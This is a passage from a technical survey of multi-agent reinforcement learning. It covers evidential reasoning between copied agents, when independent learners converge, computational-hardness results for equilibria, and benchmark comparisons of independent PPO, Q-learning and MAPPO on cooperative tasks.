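Evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues adopt, evaluates an action by what the agent should expect if it learns that it has taken it. An exact copy makes the same choice, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. More generally, suppose the agent thinks its partner is a copy with probability α and otherwise cooperates with probability q, whatever the agent does. Then:

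- cooperating earns 2[α + (1 − α)q]
- defecting earns 1 + 2(1 − α)q.

Cooperating is better if α is above one half.

Agents can also learn that they are alike. In one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so they have no reason to reward or punish each other. Suppose each starts out 25% sure that the other is a copy, and thinks that an unrelated policy would defect in the first round with probability 1/2 and in both of the first two rounds with probability 1/4. Both defect in the first round, which raises each agent's belief that the other is a copy to 40%. Both defect again in the second, which raises it to 57%, and they cooperate from the third round on. With a weak enough initial belief, they would defect forever.

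Meulemans and colleagues defend a high starting value with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

### Embedded equilibrium and the grain of truth

An embedded equilibrium, like a Nash equilibrium, requires each agent's policy to be a best response, but it doesn't assume that the others would keep their policies if the agent changed its own. Each agent judges the actions it takes by the others' actual policies, and the actions it never takes by an agreed probability distribution over possible universes, such as those in which all the agents run the same program. Mutual cooperation between twins is then an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent uses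 its own beliefs, which only have to match what actually happens in play.

Whether learning leads to such an outcome depends on a condition called the grain of truth. An agent's beliefs meet it if, for some constant C > 0, they give every history at least C times its true probability. Beliefs that give the actual universe a positive weight always meet it. When the condition holds, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even if the other agents never stop learning.

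Meulemans and colleagues proved that, in repeated games where everyone sees all the actions, embedded agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and never completely rule out any history. If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, their play approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee. Suppose agent 1 lists the policies that agent 2 might use and works out its best response. If that response is missing from agent 2's list, agent 2 has to add it, which may change agent 2's own best response, and so on. The theorem Young cited, in which players fail to learn to predict one another, follows from this difficulty. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a suitable set of hypotheses exists, containing all computable universes as well as universes whose agents can consult the same ideal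 predictor that the agent itself uses.

No computer can run this predictor, and all the agents have to share it. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical versions, such as neural networks trained to predict sequences of actions and observations, to violate the grain-of-truth condition. They do not establish how much of the benefit would remain. For now, the theory provides a standard to compare algorithms with, but not a usable algorithm.

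The guarantees also weaken outside repeated games. When agents have to learn their rewards or cannot see everything, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For instance, an agent may believe that any departure from its policy would be catastrophic, and so never try one and find out that it was wrong.

In that general setting, even the difference between the two kinds of agent partly disappears. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that treats its twin as part of the environment and considers the hypothesis that the environment copies its actions. After enough matching moves, the agent cooperates because it falsely believes that its choice causes the twin's, and nothing in the game contradicts this belief.

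### The causal reply

A defender of causal decision theory can accept the arithmetic of the evidential argument and still defect. Once the twins are running, neither one's choice affects the other's, and defecting earns one point more whatever the twin does. The philosopher David Lewis objected that evidential reasoning amounts to managing the news. People who visit doctors are sicker on average than people who don't, so an appointment is bad news about one's health, but canceling it doesn't make one any healthier.

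Meulemans and colleagues accept that causal reasoning is right for an agent separate from the world it models. But they argue that an embedded agent's deliberation is part of its universe, and that treating its action as an outside intervention discards evidence about similar agents. They choose the evidential rule because it opens new routes to cooperation and fits the way current AI models make predictions. These are good reasons to study the rule, but they do not show that a causal reasoner is wrong about the single round.

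Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the evidential rule may make an embedded agent explore even less than an ordinary agent, because it can take the mere fact that it is trying something new as evidence that it is in a bad universe.

Causal reasoning can also justify cooperation between copies if someone chooses for them in advance. A designer who installs the same program in both agents causes both moves, so the designer does best by making them cooperate. The difference between causal and evidential decision theory matters more for agents that have to decide for themselves and can only guess how similar their partners are. An evidential reasoner that mistakes an unrelated defector for a copy cooperates and earns 0.

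## Can agents that ignore one another still learn reliably?

Critics and defenders of independent learning agree that Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee when the other agents are learning too, but they disagree about what this implies. Both sides can cite theorems, though these mostly cover different games and establish different guarantees.

### Why a clock is not enough

Suppose a corridor partner goes left with probability 0.8 for the first 1,000 rounds and with probability 0.3 from then on, whatever the learner does. The learner's problem is non-stationary, but it isn't history-dependent. Anyone who knows the round number and the learner's action knows the odds of each reward. If the designer adds a clock to the state, the problem is an MDP again. (The training-stage tag of Foerster and colleagues works as a clock of this kind.)

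Adding a clock to the state doesn't help if the partner learns from its own rewards. The partner's chance of going left in round 1,001 then depends on what the learner did in rounds 1 to 1,000. In two training runs, the learner could take the same action in the same state at the same time and face different odds, because its earlier actions differed. The learner could add its whole history to the state, but it might never see the same history twice, so it would have nothing to average over.

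Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011), in *The World of Independent Learners Is Not Markovian*, worked out when this happens. An agent's local process is history-dependent if three conditions hold together:

- The partner learns, so its policy changes with experience.
- Diverging learning paths can occur. That is, two different histories can bring the agents to the same state at the same time but leave the partner with different policies.
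- The partner's policy affects what the agent sees, through the next state or the reward.

The partner with the timetable fails the second condition, since its policy at round 1,001 is the same whatever happened in earlier rounds. A partner whose actions never affect the agent's states or rewards fails the third. Two exploring Q-learners that interact at all will usually meet all three. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since tit-for-tat doesn't learn but still makes the process history-dependent for an agent that keeps no record of earlier rounds.

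### Two exploratory steps

Laurent and colleagues' example has two states, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.6. The following game reproduces its values. In state A, each agent chooses "go" or "wait". If both go, they move to state B, and otherwise they stay in A. From B they always return to A, and each agent earns 1 for that step and 0 for every other step.

The best policy is to go every time, which earns 1 every second step. That makes B worth 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26 and A worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. An agent that waits once and then goes gets the same rewards one step later, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.26. Suppose both agents have learned these values. Agent 1 now explores by waiting twice in a row, while agent 2 goes both times and stays in A. Each time, agent 2 moves its value for going 60% of the way towards 0.9 times the value of A, which multiplies its value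 for going by 0.94.

| | Agent 2's value for going | Agent 2's value for waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 4.74 | 4.26 |
| After agent 1 waits once | 4.45 | 4.26 |
| After agent 1 waits twice | 4.19 | 4.26 |

Agent 2 now prefers to wait. It has abandoned an optimal policy, although the game hasn't changed and agent 1 still prefers to go.

For agent 1, this is a diverging learning path. If agent 1 hadn't explored, the two agents would have spent those two steps going to B and back. Either way, both are in A at the same time step. If agent 1 now goes, it reaches B if it explored earlier, but stays in A if it didn't (unless agent 2 explores). Agent 1 couldn't predict which will happen even if it knew the time step.

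Still, learning can succeed even when the process depends on history. In this game, the lapse lasts only one step. Agent 2 waits, its value for waiting drops to 4.01, and it chooses to go again. The lapse also requires a high learning rate. With α = 0.1, agent 1 would have to wait eleven times in a row before agent 2 switched actions. So the theorem removes a proof that independent learners succeed, but it doesn't prove that they fail. It also suggests the remedy behind most of the positive results, which is to make each agent change slowly relative to how fast the others learn.

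### A promise that survives learning partners

If convergence to an optimal policy can't be guaranteed, one alternative is to guarantee low regret, which is the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by taking the best single action in every round. Suppose a corridor learner earned 550 over 1,000 rounds in which its partner went left 700 times. Always going left would have earned 700, so the regret is 150, or 0.15 per round. A no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

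Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) recount in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that, in games with a single state, efficient algorithms achieve low regret against any opponent, including one that adapts to the learner. So an independent learner in a matrix game can have a guarantee that doesn't require a stationary partner. The guarantee is modest, though, because it takes the partner's past moves as given. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat has almost no regret, because the partner also defected in every round after the first.

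When every agent has vanishing regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Suppose a referee draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player its part, but each player may commit to one fixed action before the draw instead. The distribution is a CCE if no player expects to gain by opting out in this way. In the corridor, if the referee tosses a coin to choose between "both left" and "both right", each agent earns 1, while an agent that opts out earns 0.5 on average. A Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the referee draws each player's action independently.

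A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is "coarse" because it only requires that players can't gain by opting out before they hear their assigned moves. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a referee always gives both players the same move, chosen at random, so that they always tie. Committing in advance to any fixed move, such as rock, also earns 0 on average, so this is a CCE. But a player who has just been told "rock" knows that the opponent will play rock too, and would win by playing paper.

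The result also concerns average play only. The agents' current policies may cycle forever while their average settles down.

### Why Nash equilibrium is a harder target

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved the best-known negative result in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs but not on the other players'. They showed that any uncoupled rule that adjusts smoothly and without randomness, using only the current state of play, fails to lead to Nash equilibrium in at least one game. This holds even if the players can see one another's current mixed policies, which independent learners can't.

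The theorem does not rule out uncoupled rules that use randomness and memory, such as the regret testing Young described. However, regret testing works by random search, so it is likely to be slow when there are many policies to search.

Researchers measure this kind of difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD ("polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs"). Its standard problem is End-of-Line, which involves a huge collection of points, some of them joined into lines. One small circuit computes the next point on a line and another computes the previous one. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another endpoint or an inconsistency between the two circuits (*On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, 2026). A solution always exists, because a line with a beginning must also have an end. But if each point has a 100-bit label, there are about 10³⁰ points, and following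 the line could take impractically long.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is the same sort of problem. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has one, but gives no fast way to find it. For two-player matrix games, the task is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022) provides part of the evidence by linking the hardness of PPAD to that of two problems used in cryptography.

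Settling for an approximate equilibrium may not help much. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Rubinstein (2017) summarizes his proof that, under a stronger hypothesis discussed below, finding even a rough approximation takes about n^(log n) steps when each player has n actions. This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For 1,000 actions each, that is about 10³⁰ steps. Rubinstein argues that if a central, specially designed algorithm can't find an equilibrium, selfish agents are even less likely to reach one.

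Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, asked whether failure to converge to Nash equilibria is due to the games themselves or to the difficulty of the computation. An earlier theorem gave a game with three actions per player in which no rule for updating the players' policies leads from every starting point to exactly the Nash equilibria. But that game depends on numerical coincidences among its payoffs, which almost no game has. Biggar and colleagues showed that convergent rules exist for games without such coincidences. The simplest one picks a Nash equilibrium and moves the policies straight towards it, slowing down near any other equilibrium on the way.

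A rule of this kind requires someone to find the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues proved that if such a rule could be computed efficiently for every such game, all PPAD problems would have fast solutions. Efficiently computing rules from two broader families would have similarly unlikely consequences. They conjecture that every convergent rule is this hard to compute, but they have not been able to prove it. An easily computed rule might take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium, so its existence wouldn't by itself contradict the hardness of finding equilibria. They also give reasons to think that the usual style of proof won't resolve the conjecture.

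### No regret with more than one state

These results make CCE look like a sensible target, since independent learners reach it quickly in matrix games. Vanishing regret is harder to achieve when the game has several states, because an agent's regret then compares its policy with every other policy it could have followed throughout, including policies that react to what has happened so far in the episode. Foster and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm, run independently by every agent, gives each of them vanishing regret in such games, even if it only has to work against copies of itself and not against arbitrary opponents.

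| Players | What the designer knows | Assumption | What the theorem rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, with policies that use only the current state | The whole game | PPAD has no fast algorithms | Any polynomial-time algorithm |
| 3, with policies that may use history | The whole game | PPAD has no fast algorithms, even randomized ones | Any polynomial-time algorithm |
| m | Only what play reveals | None | Any algorithm that needs fewer than exponentially many episodes in m |

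The proof uses the hardness of computing Nash equilibria to show a limit on what the agents can achieve. Suppose the agents play a sequence of T joint policies and all have low regret. Since they learn independently and share no random numbers, they choose their actions separately under each of the T policies. Foster and colleagues start from a two-player matrix game that is hard to solve and build a Markov game around it, with many steps per episode.

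A player who considers deviating in this larger game can watch the opening steps and work out which of the T policies the others are using, much as the corridor learner inferred its partner's type. If each observation halved the list of candidates, ten steps would narrow 1,000 policies to one. The player can then best-respond for the rest of the episode. If even this player can't gain much, the agents must have been close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game somewhere in the sequence, and one could search the sequence for it. So a fast no-regret algorithm would give a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria.

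The theorems apply to centralized learning as well as independent learning. They rule out even a single controller that knows the game and computes the whole sequence of separate policies for everyone, so seeing the others' actions or payoffs wouldn't get around the problem.

Shared randomness helps independent learners coordinate. Foster and colleagues point to V-learning, in which agents first learn independently, then use a common source of random bits to pick a moment from their learning history and act on it together. This finds a CCE efficiently because the common draw correlates the agents' behavior, as the referee does in the corridor example. Independence does put the agents at a disadvantage here, but because they lack a way to coordinate rather than a model of one another.

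The answer also depends on how strict the standard of reliability is. A group led by Erez found that agents that ignore one another can learn reliably when regret counts only deviations to policies that ignore history. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) states that this guarantee also requires that agents affect one another's losses but not one another's state transitions.

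### Making the partner hold still

The positive results restrict the game, control the timing of learning, or do both. The most direct way to control the timing is to learn in phases. In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, Arslan and Yüksel (2017) had all agents keep their policies fixed during each long phase, apart from a little exploration. Each agent therefore faces an MDP during the phase and can estimate its Q-values as usual. At the end of the phase, each agent either switches to a best response or, with some probability, keeps its old policy.

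Agents need some chance of keeping their current policy even when switching looks better. Suppose one corridor agent goes left and the other goes right. Each learns during the phase that it should match the other. If both switch, they mismatch again, and this could repeat forever. If each switches with probability one half, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them does, and then they match and have no reason to change. The chance that they still mismatch after ten phases is about one in a thousand.

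Arslan and Yüksel's proof covers weakly acyclic games, in which agents starting from any set of policies can reach an equilibrium by switching to best responses one at a time. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* notes that their method uses only deterministic policies, which limits it in zero-sum games. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, so the agents would never settle on fixed policies.

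Having agents take turns learning is a stricter version of the same idea. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan et al., 2023) showed that agents in a cooperative task may fail to converge if they all learn at once, but do converge if they update one after another. Turn-taking can still end in a poor equilibrium, as it did in the climbing game, and it is slow because only one agent learns at a time. Nekoei and colleagues therefore let all the agents learn at once, but with a lower learning rate for those waiting their turn. This method outperformed other decentralized ones on a set of cooperative benchmark tasks.

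Theory also supports having agents learn at different speeds. If one player in a zero-sum game learns much more slowly than the other, the fast player faces an almost stationary opponent and can stay close to a best response. The slow player then improves against an opponent that always responds well. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* credits Daskalakis and colleagues (2020) with a finite-time guarantee for policy-gradient learners based on this principle. The approach requires the players to agree on who learns slowly, which is an odd requirement for opponents.

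Another solution puts the different speeds inside each agent. In the actor-dual-critic method, agent i keeps action values qᵢ, a policy πᵢ and state values vᵢ, and updates them as follows:

- qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λ [ r + γ vᵢ(s′) − qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ] / πᵢ(aᵢ | s)
- πᵢ(s) ← πᵢ(s) + α [ best response to qᵢ(s, ·) − πᵢ(s) ]
- vᵢ(s) ← vᵢ(s) + β [ Σ πᵢ(a | s) qᵢ(s, a) − vᵢ(s) ]

The step size λ shrinks slowly, α shrinks faster and β fastest. The action values thus keep up with the partner's current behavior, the policy follows them, and the state values hardly move. (The division by πᵢ gives a rarely chosen action a larger step, so that all the action values change at the same average rate. The best response includes a little exploration.)

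The problem is manageable because the state values change slowly. While vᵢ(s′) is nearly constant, the agents in each state are playing something close to a fixed matrix game. Older results about fictitious play, from which joint-action learners take their forecasts, then become relevant. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* notes that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum matrix games and in games where all players receive the same payoff, but can fail to converge in others. The actor-dual-critic method converges for the same two types of game when they have many states. The agents get close to a Nash equilibrium, with an error proportional to how much they explore.

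Several groups have proved that independent policy-gradient learners converge in a larger class of games, called Markov potential games. In these games, a single function, the potential, goes up whenever one agent changes its policy to its own advantage. In effect, the agents all increase the same function, even if their rewards differ.

Mixtures of these well-behaved games are not always well behaved. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) studied team zero-sum games, in which two teams oppose each other and the members of each team share a goal but can't perfectly coordinate. Cooperation within a team and competition between two players are each tractable on their own, but finding a Nash equilibrium of the combined game is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as the general case.

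### How fast can independent learners get there?

Two papers from 2026 give rates for games in which the agents' rewards may be related in any way at all.

Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, restricts the transitions instead of the rewards. Each player controls its own state, and the others affect only its payoff. For example, households might each run a battery and pay a price that depends on everyone's demand. Each player sees only its own state, action and payoff. Its average regret shrinks as T^(−1/2) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors, so four times as many steps roughly halves the bound. The players' average play approaches a CCE in which the only deviations considered are fixed policies that use a player's own current state.

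These players update at every step, without phases or signals. Etesami explains that earlier methods froze policies for long episodes so that the data would come from a nearly stationary process, which let the agent estimate first and adjust afterwards. Without the freeze, each player has to estimate something that changes while it is being measured. The proof works because the other players can't affect the transitions that a player is trying to learn.

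Yorulmaz and colleagues drop that restriction, so their agents can push one another into different states. They also use the stricter standard, which counts deviations that depend on history. The agents learn "radically uncoupled", meaning that they share no policies, values or random bits. For episodes of H steps, the distance from a CCE after T episodes is at most proportional to T^(−3/(3H+1)). The effect of H is drastic:

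| Steps per episode | Rate | Episodes needed to cut the error bound to a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T^(−3/4) | 22 times as many |
| 2 | T^(−3/7) | 215 times as many |
| 5 | T^(−3/16) | 215,000 times as many |
| 10 | T^(−3/31) | 22 billion times as many |

Their algorithm again relies on different learning speeds. The learning rate at step h is proportional to T^(−αₕ), where αₕ = (3(H − h) + 1) / (3H + 1). In a two-step game (H = 2) with 1,000 episodes (T = 1,000), the rate is about 19 times higher for the second step than for the first. An agent's early actions determine which situations arise later, so its policies for early steps have to change slowly for it to learn stable policies for later ones.

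The basic version also assumes that after each episode every agent learns the exact value of each of its actions in every state. Agents that see only their own experience have to estimate these values, which they do by holding all policies fixed for a block of episodes, much as in Arslan and Yüksel's phases. They must also keep exploring, and every state has to occur reasonably often.

If future rewards are discounted, the agents can ignore the distant future, and a horizon proportional to log(1/ε) is enough for an accuracy of ε. The number of episodes then grows quasi-polynomially in 1/ε. This is a theoretical advance but still far from a practical guarantee. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a 51-step horizon and more than 10⁶⁶ episodes, even with its large constant set to 1. Actual learning can be much faster. In four small test games, the distance from a CCE fell visibly within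 1,000 policy updates.

### Does the refuted hypothesis matter here?

Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved that one can't hope for much better. For any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the kind of CCE that their agents learn, if the accuracy required rises fast enough with the size of the game. The proof assumes a hypothesis called "ETH for PPAD". Its name comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. The two hypotheses make different claims:

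| | ETH | ETH for PPAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | 3-SAT: can any assignment of true and false satisfy this logical formula? | End-of-Line: where is another end of a line? |
| Does a solution exist? | Not always | Always |
| Meaning of n | Number of variables | Length of the circuits' description |
| Least time needed | 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0 | 2^n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent |

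Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n), up to a constant in the exponent. This refutes ETH because it is eventually less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. But the exponent shrinks only by a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold under an older, weaker hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

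For equilibria, the logarithmic factors are decisive. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new algorithms don't directly contradict the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, because the hypothesis as originally worded already allows savings of this size.

A version without that allowance would be false. The task in End-of-Line is to find a point that passes a simple check, and one can write the check as a 3-SAT formula whose size is proportional to that of the circuits. The new algorithm therefore solves End-of-Line too, in less than 2^(cn) steps for every c. Yorulmaz and colleagues state the hypothesis in the stricter form, but their lower bound needs only the looser one. Their proof uses the hypothesis only through Rubinstein's theorem on approximate equilibria, which assumes the looser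 form.

The theorems of Foster and colleagues are even safer because they require only the assumption that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, and the theorem about unknown games requires no such assumption.

### What would settle the dispute

Settling some of the remaining disagreement will require proofs. Yorulmaz and colleagues leave open whether a fast independent algorithm exists if regret counts only deviations that ignore history. They also ask whether something weaker than a shared source of random numbers would be enough. A positive answer to either question would greatly strengthen the case for independent learning in general games. Proving the conjecture made by Biggar and colleagues would weaken the case against independent learning, because it would mean that no efficiently computed rule leads to Nash equilibrium in general, whether or not the agents model one another.

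Worst-case proofs don't show how often hard games come up in practice, and the hard games in these papers are artificial. An experiment could address this more directly by training independent learners simultaneously on a game that matters in practice, freezing their final policies, and measuring how much each agent could still gain by switching to a best response. The training would then be repeated with the same algorithm and the same amount of experience per agent, but with the agents taking turns to learn. If large gains remain only after simultaneous training, the cause is that the other agents were learning at the same time. If the remaining gains are equally large in both cases, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in exploration or in the neural networks.

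The experiment should also include agents that run different algorithms at different speeds. Nearly all the positive theorems assume that every agent follows the prescribed rule, and several require the agents to start and end their phases at the same time, which competing firms have no reason to do.

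## In cooperative tasks, does shared information during training pay?

A designer training a whole team can choose between independent learning and centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). In experiments, CTDE does better on some benchmarks and independent learning on others, even though one would expect the extra information in CTDE to help or, at worst, make no difference. Two studies of the same warehouse task reach different conclusions about which is better.

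### Failing with a fixed partner

The best-known failure of independent learning occurs in Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, where the players earn 11 if both choose a but lose 30 if one chooses a and the other b. Against a partner who explores at random, the safe action c has the best average payoff, so an independent learner gradually comes to favour it.

The partner's policy is fixed in this calculation, so nonstationarity does not explain the preference for c. The learner's local decision process is a genuine MDP, and c is the best response. Adding a clock to the state or guaranteeing that Q-learning converges would not change that. If the partner divided its other choices equally between b and c, it would have to choose action a more than 61% of the time before a became the learner's best action.

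*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) calls this problem relative overgeneralization. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium to a better one because their actions in the worse one earn more against arbitrary choices by the partner. Large penalties make this more likely but are not necessary. In one of the paper's examples, the players earn 10 if both choose a and nothing if only one does, while every combination of b and c earns between 5 and 7. Against a random partner, action a averages 3.33, b 3.67 and c 4.33, so the learner again ranks the best action last. The problem arises only when each player has at least three actions, and Wei and Luke suggest this is why researchers who used very small test games paid it little attention.

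Like players who take turns to learn, Claus and Boutilier's simulated learners both moved from c to b, which gave a reward of 7, and stayed there. Claus and Boutilier argued that both independent and joint-action learners will almost surely settle on an equilibrium in such games if their exploration fades in the right way, but it may not be the best one.

In principle, shared information is enough to solve this game, since a table of joint values includes the payoff of 11. But Lyu and colleagues showed that a central critic whose values include that payoff still gives each player the same expected update as the player's own critic would.

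Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tested nine algorithms on a 25-round version of the climbing game. Independent PPO and its central-critic version, MAPPO, both scored exactly 175 (7 a round) out of a possible 275. Independent Q-learning had the highest average, 195. Only the best joint action gives a reward above 7, so at least one of its five runs must have found it. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, all nine algorithms reached the best payoff of 10 a round when there was no penalty, but got only about 2 when the penalty was 25 or more.

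The standard example of independent learning's weakness is therefore a poor argument for CTDE as people usually practice it. The methods that work best on that example are optimistic ones, such as hysteretic and lenient learning, which need no shared information.

### StarCraft, before and after tuning

In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested independent PPO on 16 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, at the hardest setting. Each agent controls one unit, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. On the corridor map, independent PPO won 80% of its games, while MAPPO won none.

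The MAPPO figures came from an anonymous paper of the same period. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested their own algorithm, independent PPO, with a critic that received the full state, and this version did much worse on a selection of hard maps. Clipping the policy updates was essential to independent PPO's success, and clipping the critic's updates as well helped on some maps, including corridor.

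Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) got very different results with MAPPO in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. The table gives median win rates in percent on the three maps where the 2020 gap was largest. The two figures in the last column are for two versions of the central critic's input.

| Map | Independent PPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | Independent PPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
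| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 or 98.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 or 85.9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 or 63.3 |

Results depended heavily on the central critic's input. Some researchers had joined all the agents' observations into one long input, which grows with the team and did badly on maps with many units. Others had used the game's own summary of the state, which omits facts about the individual agent, such as which unit it controls and which moves are available to it. Yu and colleagues gave the critic both the summary and the agent's own observation, and in one version removed the duplicated entries.

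Other settings mattered just as much. PPO can split each batch of experience into smaller pieces and train on them one by one. When Yu and colleagues split the batches into four, MAPPO failed on every map chosen for that test. Leaving the batches whole gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. Reusing the same experience too many times also hurt performance, perhaps because it lets the policies change too much between rounds of data collection.

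Most of the difference disappeared once both versions were well tuned. On 6h_vs_8z, independent PPO's results had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs, so a lead of two to four points is too small to be meaningful. The clearest exception was a battle of 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 93.8% or 85.9% of its games and independent PPO won 69.5%. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also describes the two as typically similar on standard benchmarks, although a critic with hand-picked inputs can do better than either.

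Relative overgeneralization doesn't ruin independent learners in StarCraft, but PPO isn't immune to it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO suffered from it in a version of the Stag Hunt, a game in which hunting together earns a higher reward but hunting alone is safer. They suggest that agents cope in StarCraft because a battle unfolds over many steps, which lets them break one difficult simultaneous decision into a series of easier ones. For example, a unit can watch its neighbor start to retreat and then follow, but players in the climbing game have to commit at the same moment.

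### Where the extra information helped

The strongest result for the central critic in Yu and colleagues' study comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and use a limited supply of hints to help one another play cards in the right order. The perfect score is 25. During training, MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards as input.

| Players | MAPPO, average score | Independent PPO, average score |
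| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 |

The gap in average score between MAPPO and independent PPO grows with every added player. But with five players, their best runs were close, at 23.16 for MAPPO and 22.54 for independent PPO. Much of the difference in the averages therefore comes from independent runs that went badly, and the central critic seems to have made training more reliable rather than greatly raising the best scores.

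Papoudakis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated warehouse. Robots fetch shelves and get no reward until they deliver one, and each robot sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, MAPPO scored 49.4 and independent PPO scored 31.8. With two robots, the scores were 21.2 and 20.2. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots often block one another in the narrow aisles and two rarely do. In tasks where every agent could see everything, central and local critics did about equally well, as expected, since both had the same information.

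Sharing information during training was not enough by itself, though. COMA, MADDPG, VDN and QMIX all do it, and none earned more than 1.2 in any of the warehouses. The choice between PPO and Q-learning mattered far more there than the choice between a central and a local critic.

Some of the benefit may also be available without sharing information during training. Lee and colleagues found that memory alone let independent learners match CTDE methods in a navigation task with hidden targets. Their results for the arcade game Space Invaders are harder to interpret. MAPPO beat the independent learners although the players had little need to coordinate, and Lee and colleagues suggest this was because its critic could identify which player had earned the team's reward. But the independent learners did no worse with a team reward than with individual ones, which counts against that explanation.

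### Equal scores, different teamwork

All these comparisons rank algorithms by reward or win rate. Cardei, Landers and Doryab's *Coordination Matters* (2026) also recorded how the agents worked together. One of its tests was level-based foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid and some items require several agents to load them at the same step. The table shows results for two agents, averaged over five runs.

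| What agents see | Algorithm | Return | Failed-load rate | Items collected per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | MAPPO | 0.984 | 0.532 | 0.167 |
| Everything | Independent Q-learning | 0.994 | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Part of the grid | MAPPO | 0.981 | 0.505 | 0.120 |
| Part of the grid | Independent PPO | 0.981 | 0.507 | 0.122 |
| Part of the grid | Independent Q-learning | 0.990 | 0.242 | 0.146 |

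All of these teams had nearly solved the task as measured by return, but MAPPO's agents failed in about half of their attempts to load food, and the independent Q-learners failed in about a fifth. These failures slowed the teams down but hardly affected their return, because nearly every team eventually collected almost all the food.

In the partial-view rows, independent PPO failed about as often as MAPPO. This suggests that the difference comes from using Q-learning instead of PPO, not from training without a central critic. The central critic did make a difference with three agents and a partial view, where MAPPO earned more than independent PPO, collected food faster and divided the work more evenly.

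Independent Q-learning also lost its advantage in another of Cardei and colleagues' tests, where agents choose tasks from a shared list. If several choose the same task, the nearest agent gets it and the others lose their turn. With five agents and twelve tasks, an average of 0.53 agents lost their turn at each decision point under independent Q-learning, compared with 0.27 under MAPPO. Independent PPO and MAPPO had identical averages and margins of error in seven of nine setups. This would be expected if the central critic received no information that the agents didn't already have.

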